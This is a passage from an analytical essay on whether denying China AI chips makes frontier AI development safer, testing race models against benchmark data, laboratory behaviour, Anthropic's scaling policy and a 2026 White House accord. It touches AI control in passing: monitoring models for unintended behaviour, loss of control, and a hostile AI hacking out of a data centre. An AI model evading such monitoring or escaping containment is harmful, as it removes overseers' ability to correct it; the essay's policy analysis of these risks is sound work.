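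A government measuring a rival's AI would have this problem too, with less help. It might test a downloaded Chinese model with unsuitable software and conclude that the model was weak, while the laboratory that built it was getting far better results. The error would be largest on long tasks, where remembering earlier work matters most.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. In early October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score on LiveBench, a broad set of questions and tasks, was 81.1, and Anthropic's was 83.4. Yet later in 2026 the best Chinese model was 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

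Apart from the difference in scales, the index had changed. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models did worse on the tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. American laboratories had also released stronger models. On LiveBench, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so China had one model near the top but was still well behind in the number of good models.

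Lags measured in months are steadier, but they come from the same kinds of test and can be much shorter than the catch-up time. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If it is right about extraction, an American leader that relied on scores alone would underestimate its lead, which is the mistake that reduces safety in the example above.

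### The surprise over DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of r1 in January 2025 showed how quickly beliefs about the gap can change. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI development as a failure of coordination, takes the episode as evidence that nobody can be sure who will win. It argues that, given this uncertainty, even the current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap out of their own model, but they cite earlier work suggesting that such uncertainty makes a moratorium stable in more situations.

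The reaction to r1 offers little support for this hope. Goldstein and Salib saw it as a reason to cooperate, but Amodei saw it as a reason to tighten the chip controls. The episode also doesn't fit the no-information case well, because teams in that case stay ignorant, while many Americans who had believed their lead was large learned that it was small. In the race models, learning that a rival is close makes the leader less careful when enmity is high.

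Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Some suspect that China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. Others point to China's strengths in other areas, but she argues that many of these have little to do with frontier AI. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, none of them had a clear answer.

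This is a serious problem for premise 3. In the models, a racer who can see the gap acts on it, while Qian describes people who have the measurements and discount them. She relies mostly on conversations and public commentary, which provide little evidence of how laboratory executives make decisions. But if she is right about policymakers, further chip restrictions could increase the measured lead without making anyone in Washington feel safer. Better measurement might help less than agreeing in advance on how large a lead would be enough.

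### Counting chips

Counting chips is an obvious alternative to comparing test scores. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, they use a lot of electricity, and a developer can't raise its chip count by changing its software. Chip counts could also reveal preparations for a model that doesn't exist yet.

They are still an imperfect measure of capability, since the compute ratio implies about twice the lead that tests measure.

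Licensing makes Chinese access to chips easier to track, because suppliers have to apply under both the H200 rule and the remote-access rule, which creates records. Outright refusal makes it harder to track, because it pushes Chinese buyers towards smugglers, who hide their sales, and Huawei, whose chip output outsiders have to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that the tighter rental rules have left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity. This suggests Chinese customers are renting less there, but it doesn't show whether they have found replacements at home.

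Miscounting the smuggled chips would not matter much by itself. If there were twice as many as the Institute for Progress estimates, the compute ratio would be about 13 instead of 16. By the institute's conversion of 11 months for each tenfold advantage, that would shorten the American lead by about a month. If there were no smuggled chips, the lead would be about a month longer.

But the error matters more as the chips that outsiders can count disappear. Imagine that China has 60 units of compute that outsiders can count and about 40 that they can't, and that the estimate of the second number could be wrong by 20 either way. If chip denial removes 40 of the counted units, the best estimate of China's total falls from 100 to 60, which adds 2.4 months to the lead. The possible error is still 20 units, but it is now a third of the total instead of a fifth. A cautious American leader that always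 assumed the highest figure would estimate that the total had fallen from 120 to 80 and that its lead had grown by only 1.9 months. If it also feared that smugglers had replaced half of the lost chips, it would estimate a gain of only 0.9 months.

With these invented numbers, chip denial makes the gap harder to see. A cautious leader would still feel somewhat further ahead, unless it thought hidden supplies might have replaced everything the policy took away.

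Even an accurate count of China's chips would not reveal a secret national project that pooled them, because the total would stay the same. By the same conversion, a project with ten times the compute of today's leading Chinese laboratory could cut the American lead by about 11 months. The first signs of such a project would more likely be rival laboratories releasing fewer models, their leading researchers ceasing to publish, or one site starting to draw far more electricity than its owner could explain.

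## Whether the United States is a single racer

Export controls apply to countries, but laboratories build AI and decide how long to test it. Premise 4 is that the United States decides as one racer. Many race models assume this. The players in Stafford and colleagues' model are states, and in RAND's model, countries choose whether to accelerate. In practice, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each set their own pace. Each competes with the other four as well as with several Chinese laboratories, and denying chips to China does not widen an American laboratory's lead over its American rivals.

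### Several rivals at once

In Armstrong and colleagues' rule, s = Δ/e, only the second-placed team limits the leader's safety level, because every team has the same enmity. A footnote in their paper mentions that enmity could differ between teams, but they don't solve that case. The rule extends to it easily. The leader has to stop every rival from undercutting it, so its safety level can't exceed the lowest Δ/e among its rivals, where Δ is its lead over a given rival and e is that rival's enmity.

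As an invented example, suppose American laboratory A has a capability of 1.0, its American rival B has 0.95 and China has 0.6. B's enmity towards A is 0.3, since B would lose money and prestige if A won but would still be in the winning country. China's enmity towards A is 0.9.

| Case | Limit set by B | Limit set by China | A's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
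| Chip denial pushes China down to 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| B's enmity is 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B's enmity is 0.1 and China is at 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, halving China's capability leaves the chance of disaster at 83% because B is still right behind. When B hardly minds losing, chip denial lowers the risk only from 56% to 50%. All of that reduction comes from pushing China from 0.6 to 0.55. Pushing China lower doesn't reduce the risk further, because B is then the closest rival.

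China sets the tighter limit only if the ratio of its enmity to B's is larger than the ratio of A's lead over China to A's lead over B. In the first row, China's enmity is three times B's, but A's lead over China is eight times A's lead over B.

The same arithmetic weakens the objection that chip denial makes A less careful by provoking Beijing. If China's enmity rose from 0.9 to 1, its limit would fall to 0.40, still well above B's, so B would still set the limit and A would be no less careful.

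### How long an American laboratory stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model since has led for 100 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top up to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. By contrast, the lag between Chinese and American models has averaged seven months.

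The comparison exaggerates how close the American laboratories are, because Epoch counted a change at the top even when a laboratory's new model replaced one of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini took the top position in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, which held it for another 98 days. OpenAI therefore led for more than six months, about as long as the usual Chinese lag. Epoch also counted any increase in the score as a change at the top, even one too small to be statistically significant.

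A fairer comparison measures the lag between American laboratories and China's lag behind them in the same way. Each of the four flagship models that Anthropic released in the first half of 2026 had a score that OpenAI had reached between zero and seven weeks earlier. Alibaba's best model of May 2026 roughly matched a score that Google had reached six months earlier. These lags are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch's data. On this measure, American laboratories are still much closer to each other than to China's.

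The data also allow a rough test of which rival sets the tighter limit. In the table, the leader is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, and its lead is in index points.

| Date in 2026 | Lead over the best rival American model | Lead over the best Chinese model | Second lead divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 5.0 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 9.9 (Kimi K2.6) | 2.0 |
| 28 May | 3.0 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 8.1 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 2.7 |
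| 9 June | 0.3 (Claude Fable 5) | 8.1 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 28 |

If Beijing's enmity were three times Anthropic's, China would have set the tighter limit in April and May, and Anthropic in June. So the domestic rival doesn't always matter more. Just after a big release, the leader may be far enough ahead of its domestic rivals for its lead over China to matter.

That window may be narrower than it appears in the table. The index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and was already sharing with selected partners, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's real lead that month may have been much smaller than five points, or Anthropic may have been ahead. A laboratory also chooses its safety level over months of development, during which it can expect its American rivals to release new models.

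There is some direct evidence that laboratories respond to each other. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared an internal "code red" and moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A domestic rival made OpenAI hurry, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI tested the model less.

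### What extra laboratories do to a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. With visible capability, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and µ is the highest capability a team can have. Going from two teams to five halves the average lead. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

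| µ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The exception is the private-information column, where extra teams lower the risk when µ is 10. Only weak teams cut corners there, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. American laboratories publish scores and sell access to their models, so they are closer to the public-information case.

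Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, such as chips, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk rises. This complicates a common defence of domestic competition, that several laboratories can explore more approaches to safety than one.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes hold back to learn from a rival's experiments what is safe. They find premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are alike, as those of the leading laboratories seem to be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level can pace themselves together if the hazard is high enough. Caution is therefore possible in a close domestic race, but the laboratories need some way to agree on a slower pace and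 keep to it.

### How much faster three laboratories go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan explains why three racing laboratories take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, when they would take 69 months under a common rule.

Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. Going slower gives safety research more time, so each month of delay removes some of the danger. The first months of delay remove most, and later ones remove less. A laboratory keeps slowing down until another month would remove less danger than a certain hurdle, which Gan derives from what a month is worth to it:

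- Finishing a month sooner brings the rewards forward, which is worth r, or 0.25%.
- It also improves the laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. With N laboratories this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers it comes to 2.5%.
- If only one of three laboratories speeds up, the danger rises by only a third as much as if all three did. Each therefore compares its gain of 2.75% with a third of the danger.

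Multiplying by three gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. In general it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories finish at the same time, so none can win the prize by going faster, and they take the whole danger into account. The hurdle is then just r, the same as for a single laboratory with no rivals.

| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
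|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Competing for the prize and undercounting the danger both add to the risk. If the prize no longer depended on speed, three laboratories would take 55 months, with a 12% risk. If they still competed for it but each fully counted the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%.

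Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories are racing this hard. The gap also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. When full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The table also assumes that an extra laboratory adds danger only by changing the pace. If each one brings its own danger, laboratories don't necessarily race harder as their number rises above three, but the total risk still goes up in every case Gan tried.

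Gan leaves China out, but a Chinese laboratory can be added to the same formulas as a fourth competitor for the prize. If it is six months behind three evenly matched American ones, their hurdle is 8.1%. If chip denial doubles its lag to 12 months, the hurdle is 8.2%, and if it drops out, the hurdle is 8.3%. So removing the Chinese competitor makes the American laboratories slightly keener to race, because each then has more to gain by beating the other two. This extension ignores any danger from the Chinese system and treats the prize as purely commercial. If the prize were military, the American laboratories would partly share it, and China would matter more.

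### One laboratory slowing down

A careful American laboratory could try to set an example by slowing down. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if all three kept to that pace.

How rivals respond when one laboratory slows down depends on the size of the prize. The slowdown makes them more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But if the prize is small compared with what the laboratories own anyway, a modest slowdown by one makes the others go faster.

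Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them teach, a firm that credibly commits to being more careful should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work during 2026, but a pause that a company can end whenever it likes is not a very credible commitment.

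*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers from Han and colleagues' model into networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common, and a regulator may need to influence only the well-connected minority. The network makes almost no difference when every developer has the same number of connections. The few frontier laboratories in the United States all compete with one another, so their network looks more like one with equal connections.

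### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to four layers of control: internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the pace of AI development.

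This is the nearest the American laboratories have come to acting as one racer, and Gan's model implies that it won't slow them down. Each company still gains as much as before by arriving early. Audits could make the companies put more into safety, but some of that benefit would be lost to extra speed:

- If every laboratory put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4%.
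- If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace. But the laboratories would speed up, and it would fall only to 66%.

A 21-point reduction is still large, so the accord could be worth having even if Gan is right about speed. The model also does not account for how well the audits would work. They might reveal a dangerous AI system before its developer released it, which could matter more than the share of computing power spent on safety.

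Making the four layers law would make them compulsory, but each company could still choose how fast to develop AI. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Gan's other way to slow the race is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Short of a binding rule, this would do the most to slow the American race, but it would also help China catch up, because Chinese developers could read the findings too.

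### The case for treating the country as one racer

Supporters of chip denial can reply that the US government could stop a race among American laboratories more easily than a race with foreign ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to cut corners, but that this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Congress could bind every American laboratory to the same rule, but it has no such power over DeepSeek. So the foreign race may be the one where safety depends on a lead.

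The two are also connected, because the usual argument against binding rules is that they would let China win. Scott Alexander wrote his essay on AI safety and the race with China to answer that argument. If chip denial made a Chinese victory look unlikely, the argument would be much weaker, and Washington might adopt binding rules. The government would then control the lead and could use it on behalf of all the laboratories at once.

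Gan's figures suggest how such a lead could affect risk. The table shows the risk under a common rule that delays the laboratories' arrival by different amounts.

| Delay imposed by the common rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10 months | 52% |
| 12 months | 47% |
| 15 months | 40% |
| 51 months | 6% |

Suppose the United States could take 10 months longer without China overtaking it, and chip denial raised this to 15 months. In Gan's two-country model, cutting China's computing power by three quarters lengthens the catch-up time by about as much. With a common rule for the American laboratories, the extra five months would lower the risk by a further 12 percentage points, but without one the laboratories would race as hard as before.

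This is the best version of premise 4, and it turns the premise into a prediction about American politics. The evidence so far does not favor that prediction. In September 2026 the United States had a lead of six or seven months, and the government responded to calls for a slower pace with a voluntary accord that set no limit on speed. The people Qian asked in Washington also could not say how large a lead would be enough.

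The laboratories have asked for rules. Bueno de Mesquita, as reported by UChicago Harris, explains that a firm may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every firm relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. This is what one would expect if the laboratories were separate racers and none could leave the race on its own. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who says that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say in public. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

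### Merging the American projects

The government could also make the country a single racer by combining its laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances.

In the earlier example, chip denial works only with a merger. The table shows the leader's safety level if B's enmity is 0.3 and the merged laboratory is as capable as A.

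| | China at 0.6 | China at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| A and B merge | 0.44 | 0.78 |

Chip denial alone achieves nothing here, the merger alone achieves a good deal, and the two together achieve the most. A merged laboratory would probably also be more capable than A, since it could pool both companies' chips and researchers.

A partial merger reduces risk much less than a complete one, because the remaining laboratories still compete. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, and going from two to one lowers it to 6%.

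The Chinese government would notice a merger and might see a national project as a bid for dominance. If China's enmity rose to 1 as a result, the merged laboratory's safety level would be 0.40 instead of 0.44, still far higher than before the merger. If China instead responded by pooling its own laboratories' chips, and this raised its capability from 0.6 to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.22, erasing most of the gain from the merger.

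Running a public project alongside the private ones is a milder option. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed can make private competitors more cautious. This can be reconciled with the finding that extra teams are dangerous, because the danger depends on how much the new team minds losing. Under the rule s = Δ/e, a rival with no enmity never undercuts the leader, however close it is. A public project would have to remain just as unconcerned about losing, which might be difficult once politicians had spent billions on it.

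### Competition among Chinese laboratories

China isn't a single racer either. In June 2026 the best models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 3.5 points of each other on Epoch's index, with overlapping margins of error. These companies compete for customers, staff and scarce chips, and that rivalry may cause much of their haste.

In the several-rivals example, China's enmity of 0.9 was a guess about the Chinese government. If Chinese companies choose their own safety levels, the relevant enmity is theirs, and a company that mainly wants profits may not mind an American victory much more than an American competitor would. At an enmity of 0.3, a Chinese laboratory at 0.6 would put no limit on A. Treating the American laboratories as separate racers but China as one hostile state may therefore overstate China's importance.

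Denying China chips could change the number of Chinese racers. The remote-access rule hurts small laboratories more than the largest companies. If the small laboratories dropped out, the remaining Chinese companies would have fewer close rivals and more room to be careful. But Beijing might respond to the shortage by putting the country's chips into one project. That project would have no domestic competition, though it would be closer to the American frontier, and its enmity toward rivals would be the government's rather than a company's.

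American companies can also be laggards. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the racer most tempted to gamble is one that is behind but can still win. On Epoch's index in June 2026, xAI's best model was more than 12 points behind OpenAI's, further behind than the best model from any of those four Chinese companies. Export controls do not restrain an American laboratory in that position, which can buy all the chips it can afford.

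## Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

Premise 5 is that a leader that is further ahead uses the extra lead for safety. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does this because it has no other use for a lead. A real developer can spend a six-month lead on testing, but it can also spend it on new products, profits, military uses of AI or extending the lead to seven months. A longer lead therefore allows a developer to do more safety work but does not ensure that it will.

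### What else a lead can buy

In Gan's two-country model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if the leader and the follower both race at full speed. The 12-month halt for safety research lowers it to 29%. If the leader halts for as long but uses all its computing power to serve paying customers, the chance is 71%, and the follower overtakes it.

A leader that intends to stop may also speed up first. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the danger grows as the leader moves further beyond the level that safety research has reached. The leader is already past that level, and its most profitable plan is to race a little further before pausing. Until it pauses, it behaves exactly like a leader that will never stop. Premise 5 is therefore neither refuted by early racing nor supported by a promise to stop later.

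The reasons for denying China chips can work against premise 5. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task, before its rivals can. Someone who holds this view prioritizes slowing rivals down and rejecting any rule that slows their own side. A government that denies China chips in order to win this race will probably resist the restraint that premise 5 requires.

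Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view. They argue that racing increases several risks, including loss of control over AI and preventive war, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. This is an argument against hurrying, and a country could in principle restrict a rival's chips while developing AI slowly at home. But it would have to resist the arguments for hurrying that usually accompany such restrictions.

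### How much safety costs

If safety measures add little to the cost of AI development, a leader needs hardly any lead to adopt them. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates the direct cost of testing at a thousandth of the cost of a training run. People at AI laboratories suggested about 1% once complexity, staff and delay are included. Alexander allows perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety campaigners are likely to ask for next. On his figures, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to 9.8-fold. The Institute for Progress equates each tenfold advantage with 11 months of lead, so this would shorten the lead by about three days.

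Alexander also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. If each added 10% to the cost of training, together they would multiply it by 2.6. By the same conversion, the United States would lose about four and a half months, most of its present lead.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but argues that direct costs understate the burden of safety work, because it involves the rest of the organisation and every extra check limits how quickly teams can try things. The essay cites Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, by the essay's account, puts far more than a 2.5% strain on the business. It also argues that the young researchers laboratories most want to hire are unlikely to welcome more compliance work.

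The objection is plausible, but the number of lawyers at Facebook doesn't measure how much they slow it down, and the essay offers no estimate for AI. As a rough guide, suppose friction slowed all American research by 10%. The United States would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, so a six-month lead would last five years, or longer if Chinese developers then had less to copy. That would be a serious loss if self-improving AI were close and every month mattered, which is Strange Loop Canon's main worry. Otherwise, the present lead is probably large enough to allow for it.

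Some safety work may not reduce a leader's lead. Strange Loop Canon points out that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as getting a model to do what its users ask, and companies have to do it anyway to sell their products. Alexander adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Securing a data centre so that a hostile AI cannot hack its way out also makes it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and tags that let governments locate chips would make smuggling harder. Strange Loop Canon replies that laboratories already guard their models closely and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them.

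American laboratories' lead is already long enough for precautions that take days or weeks. If a laboratory skips a quick test today, the reason is probably not that its lead is too short, and a longer lead probably wouldn't change its decision. The case for chip denial therefore depends mostly on whether laboratories would use a longer lead for precautions that take months.

### Anthropic's clear-lead condition

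Anthropic has written down how its precautions depend on its position in the race. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

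*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains what replaced it. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, but will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead. Its reasoning could come from a race model: if it slowed down while others carried on, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

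This is good evidence that at least one developer thinks the way premise 5 requires. It is weaker evidence for chip denial, because Anthropic also has American rivals. In June 2026 its best model was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, so delaying every Chinese laboratory by a year would not have given Anthropic a clear lead.

The new policy also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure of its position. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and needs a reason to raise it. A company that couldn't tell how far ahead it was would therefore be less careful under the new policy than under the old one. Because leads are hard to measure, this change in the default could matter more than the size of the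 lead.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone who pushed for the change, concedes that Anthropic had let people think it was committed to pausing alone. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would ever do that. They also note that the commitment gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, since that could trigger a costly pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but its rivals cannot plan around this as they could around a promise to pause.

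Anthropic no longer commits to some of the most expensive precautions. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop foreign states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company now recommends the standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has concluded that meeting some of its earlier commitments unilaterally would be prohibitively costly. Alexander's 1–2% therefore cannot cover every safety measure. The choice is also risky for a leader, because a rival that steals the leader's weights can quickly catch up.

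Anthropic has also made a new commitment that applies whether or not it has a lead: it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund hope that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will copy Anthropic's new risk reports, but fear that some will use the change in Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In either case, a laboratory's safety would depend on how safe its rivals are rather than on how far ahead of them it is.

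### What leaders have done

OpenAI had the longest lead in Epoch AI's data, 352 days from March 2023. In that period it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the promise. If long leads reliably produced more safety research, the effect should have appeared here, though this is only one promise by one company, and OpenAI may have used its lead for safety in other ways.

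The US government has mainly tried to extend its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. A congressional commission had recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The White House Accord set no limit on the speed of development. The government looks less like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model than like the leader in Goldstein and Salib's contest with momentum, where the winning side has the most reason to push on. Officials may also think the danger is small, in which case no realistic lead would make them slow down.

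Dario Amodei moved towards restraint during 2026. In a January essay, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He discussed chip controls on China alongside safety research and transparency rules. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

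A growing lead does not explain this shift well. Chinese models were about as far behind in late 2026 as they had been on average since 2023, and the American laboratories were very close to each other. Amodei and the others may have come to see AI as more dangerous. In the race models, a leader that fears a disaster more becomes more careful whatever the size of its lead, so the episode fits the models but does not support the claim that a longer lead was needed.

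For the same reason, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are hard to use as evidence. They show that a laboratory can stop some of its work while a rival is close behind. They would support premise 5 only if they were longer or more frequent when the laboratory was further ahead, and there have been too few to establish that. A better test would compare how long a laboratory tests each model with how far ahead of its nearest rival it was when the model finished training. If premise 5 is right, testing times should have been longest when GPT-4 was unchallenged and shrunk as rivals caught up.

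### Slowing down alone

Gan compares several ways the leader could pursue safety while the follower races at full speed. The last two columns cover the two versions of the model, one in which the first arrival ends the danger from both countries and one in which it does not.

| What the leader does | Does it stay ahead? | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if both carry on |
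|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months to do safety research | Yes, just | 29% | 94% |
| Races, but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power at its customers' expense | Yes | 57% | 99% |
| Puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout | Yes | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | Yes | 97% | 99% |
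| Lets its researchers use only models that are some months old | Yes | 87% | 97% |

The 12-month halt reduces the risks in the first column more than any other option, but it does little for those in the second because the follower's own system remains almost as dangerous as before. The halt's effect also depends on how fast AI develops. If the last stretch of development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best-timed halt lowers the risk from 87% to 49%.

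In the third row, the leader doesn't need a lead. It goes as fast as before and makes room for the extra safety research by serving fewer customers, which reduces its revenue. If Gan's numbers are even roughly right, a laboratory that says China is too close for it to do more safety work could still do a good deal more by accepting lower revenue.

The rules in the last two rows are worse than racing. Without a follower, they lower the risk from the leader's own system from 75% to 65% and 68%, so a regulator that looked only at American laboratories would think both had worked. But they slow the leader late in development, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then gets close to the leader at a high level of capability, having done less safety research, and the risk from its system rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule about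 older models.

This conflicts with the common argument that a leader should save its lead and stop late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the view behind it, that safety research depends on having very capable models, both to study and to help with the work. Gan's model leaves out this advantage of waiting because it treats safety research as equally productive at every stage. It does show the danger of waiting until near the end, when the follower can do the most harm by catching up.

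A leader can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. Once the two are level, the follower has nothing left to copy, so the leader must put about as much computing power into capability research as the follower does. In Gan's example, this is 0.86% of the leader's total computing power. The follower would overtake after about 14 months if the leader kept to the slowest pace in the previous section, at which American laboratories under a common rule used 0.06% of their computing power for capability research.

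Chip denial does let the leader put a smaller share of its computing power into capability research. If the United States has 16 times China's computing power and China puts half of its own into capability research, the American minimum is about 3%. Cutting China's computing power by three quarters would lower that minimum to 0.8%. But a leader at the minimum has no time in reserve, and going that slowly isn't the safest choice in Gan's model. If the leader keeps safety research at 5%, the best steady share for capability research is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% risk. At 0.85%, the risk is 72% because the follower stays close behind for so long.

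### When safer technology invites more risk

A leader that spends its lead on safety research will make AI safer to deploy, and both sides may respond by deploying it sooner. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. People take more risk because each attempt has become less likely to cause harm, not because another party will bear the harm, as in moral hazard.

One example in *Safety Not Guaranteed* starts with a leader one step ahead of a laggard, an enmity of 0.3, and a 5% chance of disaster if the leader deploys its weaker version. The table varies the danger of the most capable version each state knows how to build. The overall risks come from solving the model with the paper's parameters.

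| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they become level | 4% |
| 18% | The laggard waits and the leader uses the weaker version, but both use the most capable one if they become level | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most capable version at once | 17% |
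| 6% | Both deploy their most capable version at once | 6% |

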